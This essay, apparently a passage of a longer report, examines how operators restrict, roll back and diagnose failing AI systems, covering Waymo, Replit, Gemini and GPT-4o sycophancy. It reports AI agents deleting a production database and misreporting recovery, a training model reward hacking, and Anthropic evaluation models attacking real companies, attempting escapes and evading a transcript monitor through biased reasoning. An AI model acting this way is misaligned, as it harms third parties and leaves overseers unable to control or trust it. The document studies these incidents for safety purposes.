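The Atlanta pause lasted a week. Waymo said it would keep watching the weather and pause again if necessary, according to AJC (2026). Amy Witherite, a personal injury lawyer, called the restart premature and wanted companies to demonstrate safe driving in bad weather first. Her firm may have an interest, but the objection is reasonable because, although the storm had passed, Waymo was still developing its flood software. San Antonio riders had to wait until September. By then Waymo had made its weather alerts react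 faster and improved how its software detects and steers around floodwater, according to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026).

Waymo suspended service in the Bay Area on November 18 because of heavy rain and local flooding (CBS News, 2026, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*). That morning, one of its cars came to water spouting from manholes on Oak Street in San Francisco and stopped in front of it, blocking one of the few passable lanes (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street*). Stopping is much better than driving into the water, but it holds up the traffic behind the car, so there is still a case for suspending service during storms.

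### Restricting a software agent's permissions

For software agents, permissions are the natural thing to cut. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr.AI, was building an app with an AI coding agent from the software company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the production database, which holds the live app's data. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, and he recovered the data manually, as Fortune (2025) reported. The damage was fairly small. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* notes that it was a demo app, though Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work.

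In a July 20 post quoted by NDTV (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted production data. He called this "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". Over the weekend, he said, Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones. It was also working on a mode in which the agent can plan and chat but can't change the code. He added that Replit kept backups and that users could restore a whole project with one click.

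At the time, Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production, according to heise online. The incident was therefore possible because the agent could change live data. A code freeze given as an instruction works only if the agent follows it, but if the agent has no permission to delete live data, the database rejects the command regardless of what the agent has understood.

With separate environments, the agent works on a development copy while the live app runs on another database. After Replit made this change, developers had to move database changes into production by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. The agent can still damage the development copy. The weak point is the move to production, where a person may carry a mistake across. Replit warns in its documentation that publishing some database changes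 requires careful planning to avoid downtime or data loss.

With read-only access, an agent can look at records but can't change or delete them. Replit says its database tool opens production databases this way. Read-only access suits an agent that needs live data to diagnose a fault. It doesn't protect confidential data, because an agent that can read customer records and send email can copy the records into a message.

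When irreversible actions require approval, the agent prepares a command and the system holds it until a person agrees. Someone first has to work out which actions are irreversible. A deleted file may be recoverable from a backup, but an email can't be taken back once someone has read it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* suggests asking what damage an agent could do with its tools and permissions, whether each harmful action can be undone, and where a person could step in.

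The same article describes a case in which Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, tried to create a folder and the command failed. The agent assumed it had worked and moved a user's files, one by one, into the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. An approval rule for delete commands wouldn't have caught this, because the agent only used move commands. A rule covering every command would have, if the person was still reading the requests carefully after approving the first hundred. Backups that the agent can't alter are probably a better defense against this kind of accident.

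Replit's separation of databases seems a well-chosen restriction. It removes the access that allowed the damage and leaves the agent free to write and test code, which is what people use it for. The planning mode restricts much more, so it makes sense as an option during a code freeze but not as the default.

### Google's pause on images of people

Chatbot operators often have to restrict a topic, and topics are hard to define precisely. In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini chatbot was adding racial diversity to historical scenes where it made no sense. Some of its pictures of German soldiers in 1943, for example, showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. On February 22, Google paused the generation of all images of people, including those with no historical setting, but Gemini could still draw landscapes, animals and objects.

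The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the Google executive in charge, gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts that clearly should not produce a range. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

The condition in the notorious pictures was something like "people in a setting that determines what they looked like", which is narrower than "people". Software would have had trouble recognizing that condition, since it would need to know the history of every setting a user might name. Detecting whether a prompt asks for a person is much easier. Google in effect gave up more safe uses, such as drawing a cartoon chef for a menu, in return for a higher r.

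The cut was also too narrow in one respect, because a pause on pictures did nothing about Gemini's written answers. Users were complaining about some of those as well, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, acknowledged problems with both text and images in a memo to staff that month.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected the ability to generate images of people to return within weeks, but it took six months. At the end of August 2024, Google began restoring it with a new image model, Imagen 3, starting with paying subscribers writing in English. Google kept narrower limits, including bans on photorealistic images of identifiable people and on depictions of minors.

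### Too narrow or too broad

A restriction that is too narrow leaves the danger in place while making it seem resolved, as happened with Waymo's first flood limits and xAI's decision to restrict Grok's image generation to paying subscribers. If the restriction is too broad, people lose safe uses and some turn to worse alternatives. The operator may also lift it before the repair is ready, because every extra day costs money and annoys customers.

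Most operators can miss fewer hazards by accepting more unnecessary restrictions, or the reverse, by changing what triggers a restriction. Suppose a city has 60 rainy days a year and floods on four of them, and that forecasters issue alerts on ten days, including three of the four flood days. A restriction triggered by alerts stops service on ten days and misses one flood. A restriction triggered by any rain misses none but stops service on 60 days. The extra 50 days without service are worthwhile only if the cars would do more harm on the missed flood day than 50 days of lost service would. That could be true if a car might drown a passenger, but not if it would only get stuck in a puddle.

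When the possible harm is severe and the cause is unclear, it's usually better to restrict the system broadly at first and narrow the restriction as engineers learn more. Waymo started with narrow limits and broadened them after a second flood showed they were inadequate. The case for starting broadly is weaker where people depend on the service, or where the harm is mostly embarrassment, as it arguably was with Gemini's pictures.

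Some restrictions also stop the operator from learning. Smith pointed out that Waymo needs data on flooded roads, probably from a lot of driving or from supervised manual driving. A parked fleet collects none. Restricting users or adding supervision can let the operator keep collecting data. According to CultureMap San Antonio, Waymo's cars drove in the city for a few weeks without customers before riders returned. This protected riders but not other people on the road.

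## Reverting to an earlier model

When a failure starts with an update, the company usually loses less by rolling back than by suspending the system, because it may give up only the improvements that came with the update. A rollback works only if the company restores every part of the system that matters and has an earlier version worth restoring.

### What a rollback has to restore

The model is only one of the parts that shape a chatbot's answers:

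| Part | What it does | What can happen if it stays at the new version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Determine how the model responds to any given text | The fault remains, if training caused it |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions before each conversation | Instructions meant for the new model push the old one too far |
| Filters | Block some requests and answers | They miss bad answers that only the old model gives |
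| Tools | Let the model search the web, run code and so on | The old model uses them wrongly, or gains access it never had |
| Memory | Feeds notes from a user's past chats back to the model | The old model reads what the faulty one left behind |
| Routing | Decides which model answers which request | Some requests still go to the faulty version |

To revert the whole system, engineers first look up which versions of the weights, prompt, filters and tool settings ran together before the update. If nobody kept a record, they have to guess. They load the old versions on separate servers and test them as a unit. Then they decide what to do about memory. They change the routing last and move users over in stages.

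Reverting only one part can produce an untested system. With two versions of each of the six parts, there are 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations, and the operator may have run only two of them, all old and all new. Most of the other 62 probably work, but some won't. For example, a developer might find its new model too blunt and add an instruction to be warm. If the developer later reverts only the weights, the old model, which was already warm, gets the same instruction and becomes overly effusive.

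Sometimes an operator has a good reason to mix versions. If the new filters block a recently discovered trick for getting dangerous instructions out of the model, restoring the old filters would let the trick work again. The operator should then keep the new filters and test them with the old weights before reverting, though it may not have time to do so.

Memory is probably the hardest part to revert. Suppose a faulty model tells a man that his perpetual motion machine is brilliant, and the system saves a note that he is a gifted inventor. The restored model will read that note in his next chat. The operator could delete everything saved since the update, but that would also delete a new note about his daughter's peanut allergy.

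A developer can't roll back a model whose weights it has published, because it no longer controls the copies. It can take down the download page, publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it can't force them to. Others may also have built variants on the faulty weights, and those keep circulating under other names.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known rollback was of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. An update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honesty. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

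The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought that user feedback had probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

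Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of users on the old one. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time chatting with each new model, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch process did not include an evaluation for sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and decided to launch.

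The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see problems with the model's behavior, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began a full rollback to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

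The prompt change was a stopgap. Fortune (2025) reported that it replaced an instruction to match the user's tone with one to be direct and avoid flattery. Such an instruction doesn't change the weights, so the tendency to flatter remains and may show when the instruction has less effect. The prompt may also have been part of the original problem. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, an OpenAI employee said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and Lambert (2025) notes in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that both the weights and the prompt had changed. OpenAI didn't specify in either post which prompt ran with the restored weights, or whether it removed anything from users' memories.

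OpenAI then changed its launch rules. Hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems can now block a launch, as other safety risks already could. The company committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. These rules are sensible, but OpenAI didn't set a threshold for blocking a launch. If three out of ten testers feel that a model is slightly off, someone at OpenAI still has to decide whether to block it.

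### Signals that looked like evidence of safety

The update did well on the offline evaluations, which measured things like math, coding and general chat. None of them tested for sycophancy, so a model that flattered everyone would probably have scored just as well. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, along with some high-stakes questions on topics like suicide and health. Tests for misuse would give OpenAI little information about how the model answers a well-meaning user who asks for an honest opinion of a business plan.

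The A/B test was worse than uninformative. It measured, among other things, how often users clicked thumbs-up, and OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of clicks. If flattery earns clicks, a flattering model will tend to win. Suppose one update in ten is sycophantic, and that 90% of sycophantic updates win their A/B tests, compared with 60% of healthy ones (again, these numbers are invented). After a win, the chance that the update is sycophantic rises from 10% to

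(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

Suppose expert testers feel uneasy about 70% of sycophantic updates and 10% of healthy ones. If they feel uneasy about this one, the chance that it is sycophantic rises to about 54%, assuming their unease doesn't depend on the A/B result. With numbers like these, a few testers' vague unease should have outweighed the A/B test. Software developer Simon Willison (2025) also makes this criticism in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's post. He says OpenAI's biggest miss was letting its automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the testers.

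The testers may have been less vague than OpenAI suggested. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But The Decoder, summarizing a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. By that account, the version, internally labeled HH, won its A/B tests because users came back more often, and management put engagement first. If the Times is right, a sycophancy evaluation might not have changed the decision, because management already had the warning.

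### Was the earlier version safe?

According to The Decoder, the March 2025 version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders began getting emails that month from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. These emails, which began weeks before the bad update, were one of the first signs of trouble. So the rollback reversed a sudden worsening of an existing problem.

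Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, published *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (2025) ten days after the rollback began. He concluded that the sycophancy problems were "far from fixed" and that ChatGPT might even have over-corrected, as Tangermann reports in *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You're Quitting Your Job*. OpenAI might have caused any over-correction by leaving an instruction against flattery in place after restoring a less flattering model, but this is only a guess.

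Tangermann's own trials were just as mixed. ChatGPT praised a plan to peel oranges for hire, and cheered when told that the user had quit a job to pursue it. But it warned that a scheme for mailing in piggy-bank coins and sharing them out could cost more in postage than the coins were worth. A few prompts like these can show that flattery still happened, but not how often, or whether it had become rarer since April.

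Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They had the model Kimi K2 play a user drifting into conspiracy theories, mania or pseudoscience, starting from 14 opening prompts. They ran each prompt for 20 turns with GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5, both in the ChatGPT interface and through the API, the connection that other companies' software uses. This produced 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. Two research assistants graded every reply for four good behaviors, such as pushing back, and four bad ones, such as sycophancy and reinforcing delusions, rating the strength of each from 1 to 3.

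In the ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o scored three times as high as GPT-5 for bad behavior per turn. The two models suggested outside help about equally often, but GPT-4o's suggestions peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. In one conversation about vaccines, GPT-4o offered to write a fictional whistleblower memo about tampered vials, and then a fake internal denial to go with it.

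The study is limited because the simulated user may not behave like a real one, 14 conversations per setting is a small sample, and the graders agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.41 on individual behaviors). Kirgis and colleagues ran the API tests in October 2025, and OpenAI could have changed GPT-4o again by then. They also had no results for the April 25 version, so their data can't show how much the rollback helped, only that the model was still encouraging delusions months after it.

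GPT-4o's score for bad behavior was nearly twice as high through the API as in ChatGPT, and the model referred people to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT. If the two are the same model, as OpenAI presents them, the difference came from the prompt, filters, routing and other software around the weights. A company that reverts the weights and checks them through the API could easily misjudge how the model will behave for its users.

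OpenAI probably had no earlier version without the fault. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compares advice from eight language models with advice from people to look for social sycophancy, which it defines as protecting the user's self-image too much. Futurism's *Calling a Spade a Shovel* describes a test of this kind on 4,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum judged that the poster had, chatbots sided with the poster 42% of the time. That figure covers several chatbots, so it doesn't measure GPT-4o alone.

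GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for most of another year. OpenAI removed it in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but brought it back for paying subscribers after they objected. In its retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) said some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. They also liked the model's manner, which resembled the fault that caused the April rollback. If the results of Kirgis and colleagues carry over to real users, OpenAI brought back the more dangerous of the two models because people preferred it.

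OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, that could still be several hundred thousand people. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) reports that by then the company faced eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) describes another suit that July. These are allegations, and a complaint about GPT-4o may not concern a single version, because OpenAI updated the model repeatedly.

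VentureBeat reported that OpenAI would end API access to the chat version of GPT-4o on February 16 but keep other variants available to developers.

### Rolling back during training

A developer can also roll back a model that is still in training. Developers regularly save checkpoints during training, which are copies of the model's weights, and can resume from any of them. Because no users are involved, the developer loses only the computing time spent since the checkpoint and whatever the model learned in that time, good and bad.

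*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how Anthropic reverted to an earlier model in February 2026 while training Mythos Preview. The model was being trained by reinforcement learning in environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring. Anthropic saw signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing the task. Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some environments mentioned a reviewer, but the model had begun writing these notes in others that didn't. It was also adding too many disclaimers and caveats to collect a reward that Anthropic had meant for honesty.

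Anthropic threw away three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits. The choice of checkpoint matters because a habit can start before anyone notices it. Suppose it appears in 1% of answers after one day, 5% after two and 25% after three, which is when engineers spot it. If they go back one day, the habit is still in 5% of answers, and more training may strengthen it again. OpenAI had a somewhat similar problem when it returned to the March version of GPT-4o, which came before the public outcry but was already sycophantic.

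Anthropic also changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn the same habits again. Without this, the rollback would mostly have delayed the problem, because the same tasks would have kept rewarding the same tricks. Anthropic's account doesn't include figures for how often the habits occurred before and after, so it's hard to judge how well the changes worked.

The changes didn't fix all of Anthropic's environments. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged over 10% of those in use for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks. It put the flagged environments back into use only after repairs. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to its incidents that summer, after which it paused some evaluations.

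### What a rollback proves

If a rollback restores the whole system, the operator returns to a version with a known record. This is very useful in an emergency because the operator knows roughly what will go wrong and how often. But the record only covers problems that somebody was looking for. The March version of GPT-4o had served hundreds of millions of people for at most eight weeks, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy.

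A model's record can also go out of date without the model changing, because people start using the model for other things. OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. The model behind a name may also change. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October results for GPT-5 through the API with results from August. Bad behaviors outnumbered good ones by roughly ten to one in August, but good ones outnumbered bad ones by a similar margin in October. An operator that wants to be able to go back needs to save the exact version, since one name may refer to several.

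The rollback provides no evidence about the replacement. Newer models aren't reliably less sycophantic. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), the average sycophancy of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 for version 2.0 to 1.83 for 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for 3.0, which was statistically indistinguishable from 2.0. The rise was small on average but concentrated in certain categories and model variants. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave more reasons for a user's view than against it, with no significant trend among models released since 2024.

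GPT-5 seems to have been less sycophantic than GPT-4o, but it still averaged nearly one sycophantic behavior per turn in the ChatGPT interface. A developer preparing a replacement could start by running its new sycophancy test on the version it withdrew. If the test doesn't flag that version, a good score for the replacement is very little evidence that the problem is fixed.

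## Finding the cause and testing the fix while the system is restricted

Once a restriction or a rollback has stopped the immediate harm, engineers can look for the cause without exposing more people to it. A sensible procedure has six steps:

1. Preserve the records, including logs, prompts, settings and the exact version of the model.
2. Search past operation for the same fault.
3. Reproduce the failure.
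4. Change one suspected cause at a time and see whether the failure still happens.
5. Test the fix on the original case and on variations of it.
6. Run the system under supervision, with the restriction still in place.

Saving the records comes first because ordinary repairs destroy evidence. If an engineer updates the model without keeping the old version, nobody can reproduce the failure. The order of the later steps isn't strict, since a late search result can show that the diagnosis was wrong.

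### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

Anthropic publicly went through most of these steps in 2026, after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. In these tests, a model tries to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data, which shows the developer what an attacker could do with the model. Anthropic runs them without the safeguards against hacking that its released products have.

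Anthropic began reviewing its old evaluations on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, after finding runs in which its model Claude might have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In one, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed. In another, which spanned four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's systems and stopped after identifying the company as real.

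All three happened in test environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did | Its diagnosis at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 23 | Stopped all cyber evaluations | None yet |
| July 30 | Disclosed three incidents | Mostly an operational failure |
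| August 31 | Reported new safeguards and the restart of most paused work | An operational failure plus two faults in the models, still under study |
| September 9 | Published a longer investigation and a fourth incident | Serious faults in the models, with no single root cause |

### Searching past operation

The first search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, the company had an AI agent find the relevant transcripts (logs of everything a model wrote and did in a run), but the agent missed some. Staff found the missing set in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. It contained a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and happened in January. Anthropic had said in July that the earliest incidents happened in April.

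Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

Checking whether a search finds the known cases again is useful, but four cases are too few for a strong test. A search that misses one incident in five would still find all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴), if each is equally easy to find. The reviewer was also a version of the model under investigation, so it may have overlooked some of the same things that model would.

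Waiting for complaints would have been a worse way to find incidents. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that almost no other developer could run a search on this scale, and that even with it, Anthropic didn't find a January incident until August.

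### Changing one thing at a time

Anthropic could replay the incidents because it had kept the full transcripts and the models. Researchers started a model from a chosen point in the transcript, sometimes after editing the text before it, and recorded what the model did next. They could estimate an edit's effect by repeating this many times with and without the edit.

In July, Anthropic had attributed the attacks mainly to the models' belief that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. If that was right, evidence that the systems were real should have stopped them. The researchers tested this by replaying Mythos 5's run from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, with such evidence added. The model then noted that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45%, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement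 that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, had already identified the company as real, so more evidence of this made almost no difference. It engaged with the company's site in 69% of unedited replays and 67% of those with the extra evidence. The figure fell to 23% when the researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when they added an explicit prohibition from the operator. Opus 4.7 seems to have treated the site's being reachable and having the right name as permission.

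The replays also undermined the most encouraging finding in the July report, that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself. When researchers restarted that model from the moment it recognized a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every further ten actions, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

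Some edits tested possible fixes. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when it was reminded which systems were in scope immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came between the reminder and that action. This is a reason to doubt that a scope statement at the start of a long run is enough, although a statement might work better before the model has begun an attack than during one. The research model always gave up within four turns of losing its intended target if its instructions offered a way to abandon an impossible task without penalty. Adding that option to every evaluation would take little work.

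### From an operational fault to a fault in the model

On July 30, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where the harness is the software that runs the model during a test. It based this judgment largely on the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

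Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased, because they read evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and that they were reckless, tending to keep pursuing a task even when this could do harm.

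The Next Web, by contrast, read the same report as showing a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures, because all four incidents happened in one partner's environments. The misconfiguration was necessary for the incidents to happen. But when a failure needs two causes, removing either one prevents it, so showing that a sealed environment would have prevented the incidents doesn't rule out the models' behavior as a cause.

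An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, is good evidence that the models were also at fault. AISI had given the models internet access on purpose, so nothing was misconfigured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 still went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the evaluation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, but the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

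The diagnosis affects what an operator should restrict. If only the partner's environments were faulty, Anthropic could keep using Mythos 5 everywhere else. If the model was also at fault, every place where it runs without safeguards needs attention, including at some outside partners. At the end of August, Anthropic was still writing safety practices for those partners.

Anthropic also searched the model's training for the origin of the biased reasoning. It found no single root cause, but removing some early training tasks meant to teach the model to respect boundaries probably contributed. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with those tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs, and employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now calls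 removing the tasks a mistake.

Comparing the two versions couldn't isolate the effect of the tasks, because the second also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Researchers therefore resumed training from a checkpoint in the middle of the original run, with a broader set of boundary tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

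### Testing the fixes

Anthropic had two kinds of fix to test: monitoring that could stop a model during a run, and newer models with different training.

Anthropic tested its monitors by replaying the first three incidents. Its new live monitors, which block apparent escapes from a test environment, caught the behavior reliably. An older monitor, which reads transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the actions as having no real consequences. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. Without the replay, Anthropic might have kept relying on a monitor that would probably have missed its worst incident.

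To test the models on varied cases, researchers built simulated scenarios. In the first, a model had a hacking exercise that it could solve only by going outside the stated scope. In the second, it had ordinary technical work that it couldn't finish without probing or breaking out of its closed environment. Anthropic reports these results:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, hacking exercise | Runs with an attempted escape, ordinary work |
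| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasizes that its newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5. They did, but in the hacking exercise they did worse than Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in four runs. So a score of about 30% can't be taken as a sign that a model is safe to run with an open connection. The escape results are more encouraging, especially for Mythos 5.1. (Anthropic's text calls Mythos 5 the most likely to attempt an escape, but its own figures put Sonnet 4.6 higher.)

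Replays of the original incidents also gave uneven results. Opus 5 declined to continue every time at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, but almost never at the point where the research model had started on its target's neighbors. An operator that had tested only the Mythos 5 incident would have thought the problem was solved.

The rates in the table are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior. The newer models also acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. Anthropic is therefore unsure how far these results apply to real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behavior as important evidence of a fault. That seems safer, because Mythos 5 made similar statements when the systems were real.

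The improvement is also open to doubt. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being evaluated. If it was awareness, the models may not behave as well in real use. Testing them in a more convincing simulation would help show which explanation is right.

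### Restarting before the cause is settled

Anthropic restarted most of the paused work before it had finished investigating the models. It had paused outside partners' cyber evaluations of unreleased models, its own cyber evaluations for a shorter time, and its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Both kinds of evaluation and most of the training had resumed by August 31. Some environments stayed paused until someone could review them by hand or the company could deploy an updated monitor. The same post described the investigation as ongoing.

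Anthropic told Axios that it paused some training to give itself time to deploy real-time monitoring and harden its closed environments (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). By that standard, training could resume once the protections were ready, even if no one could explain the models' behavior.

Partners had to accept new conditions. By default, they must run cyber evaluations without internet access and verify this before each one. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, confirm that the exercise is solvable, state what is in scope, and monitor the run so that they can end it. Checking solvability matters because in two of the four incidents the intended target had become unreachable before the model looked elsewhere.

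Whether it is reasonable to restart before the cause is settled depends on how well containment works without a better model. For these evaluations,

expected incidents = runs × chance that a run reaches the internet by mistake × chance that the model then does harm.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer makes 100,000 runs, one in 10,000 reaches the internet, and the model does harm in 80% of the runs that do. The developer should expect eight incidents. If new isolation and monitoring stop 99% of the leaks, the expected number falls to 0.08. Without those measures, a better model that does harm in 30% of the leaked runs would reduce it only to three. A developer with containment this good could sensibly restart without knowing why its model misbehaves.

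The calculation is too optimistic if the same fault weakens both protections, as happened when Mythos 5's reasoning misled the older monitor. Closing the network connection avoids this problem because it blocks access regardless of the model's reasoning. There is therefore a good case for restarting sealed evaluations early, and a weaker one for evaluations that need the internet. For those, Anthropic said it would work with evaluators to determine whether they could reliably detect and stop a model that went out of scope.

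Waiting also has a drawback here that it doesn't have for a robotaxi service. A developer uses these evaluations to find out how dangerous its next model is, so if it kept training models during a long pause, it would know less about how dangerous they were.

AISI took a similar approach but announced its conditions first. After its incident, it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and committed to making three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs evaluations. It resumed most of its evaluation work about two months later (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026) and published its investigation of the model three weeks after that. AISI (2026) argues that an evaluation environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

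Anthropic's diagnosis still lacks an outside check. By September 9 the company had signed an agreement for METR to independently investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to a wide range of transcripts and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. METR doesn't appear to have published a result by early December.

METR has published other work on Anthropic in the meantime. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although METR could still share its main conclusions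 about risk. If the incident report comes out on similar terms, readers may learn whether METR agrees with the diagnosis without being able to see why.

### Re-certification and exit criteria

Anthropic used a stricter kind of restart after its April freeze, during which it flagged over 10% of its training environments. It had been producing new environments faster than it could check them, and had found that some runs accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which could teach a model to hide what it is really doing. During the freeze, the company rebuilt the underlying software and the review process, and asked the people who built each environment to test and repair it. Every repaired environment had to pass a new certification before it could be used in another training run.

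If a pause has a fixed end date, a faulty environment comes back when the pause ends unless somebody objects. Re-certification instead keeps the environment out until somebody has shown that it works.

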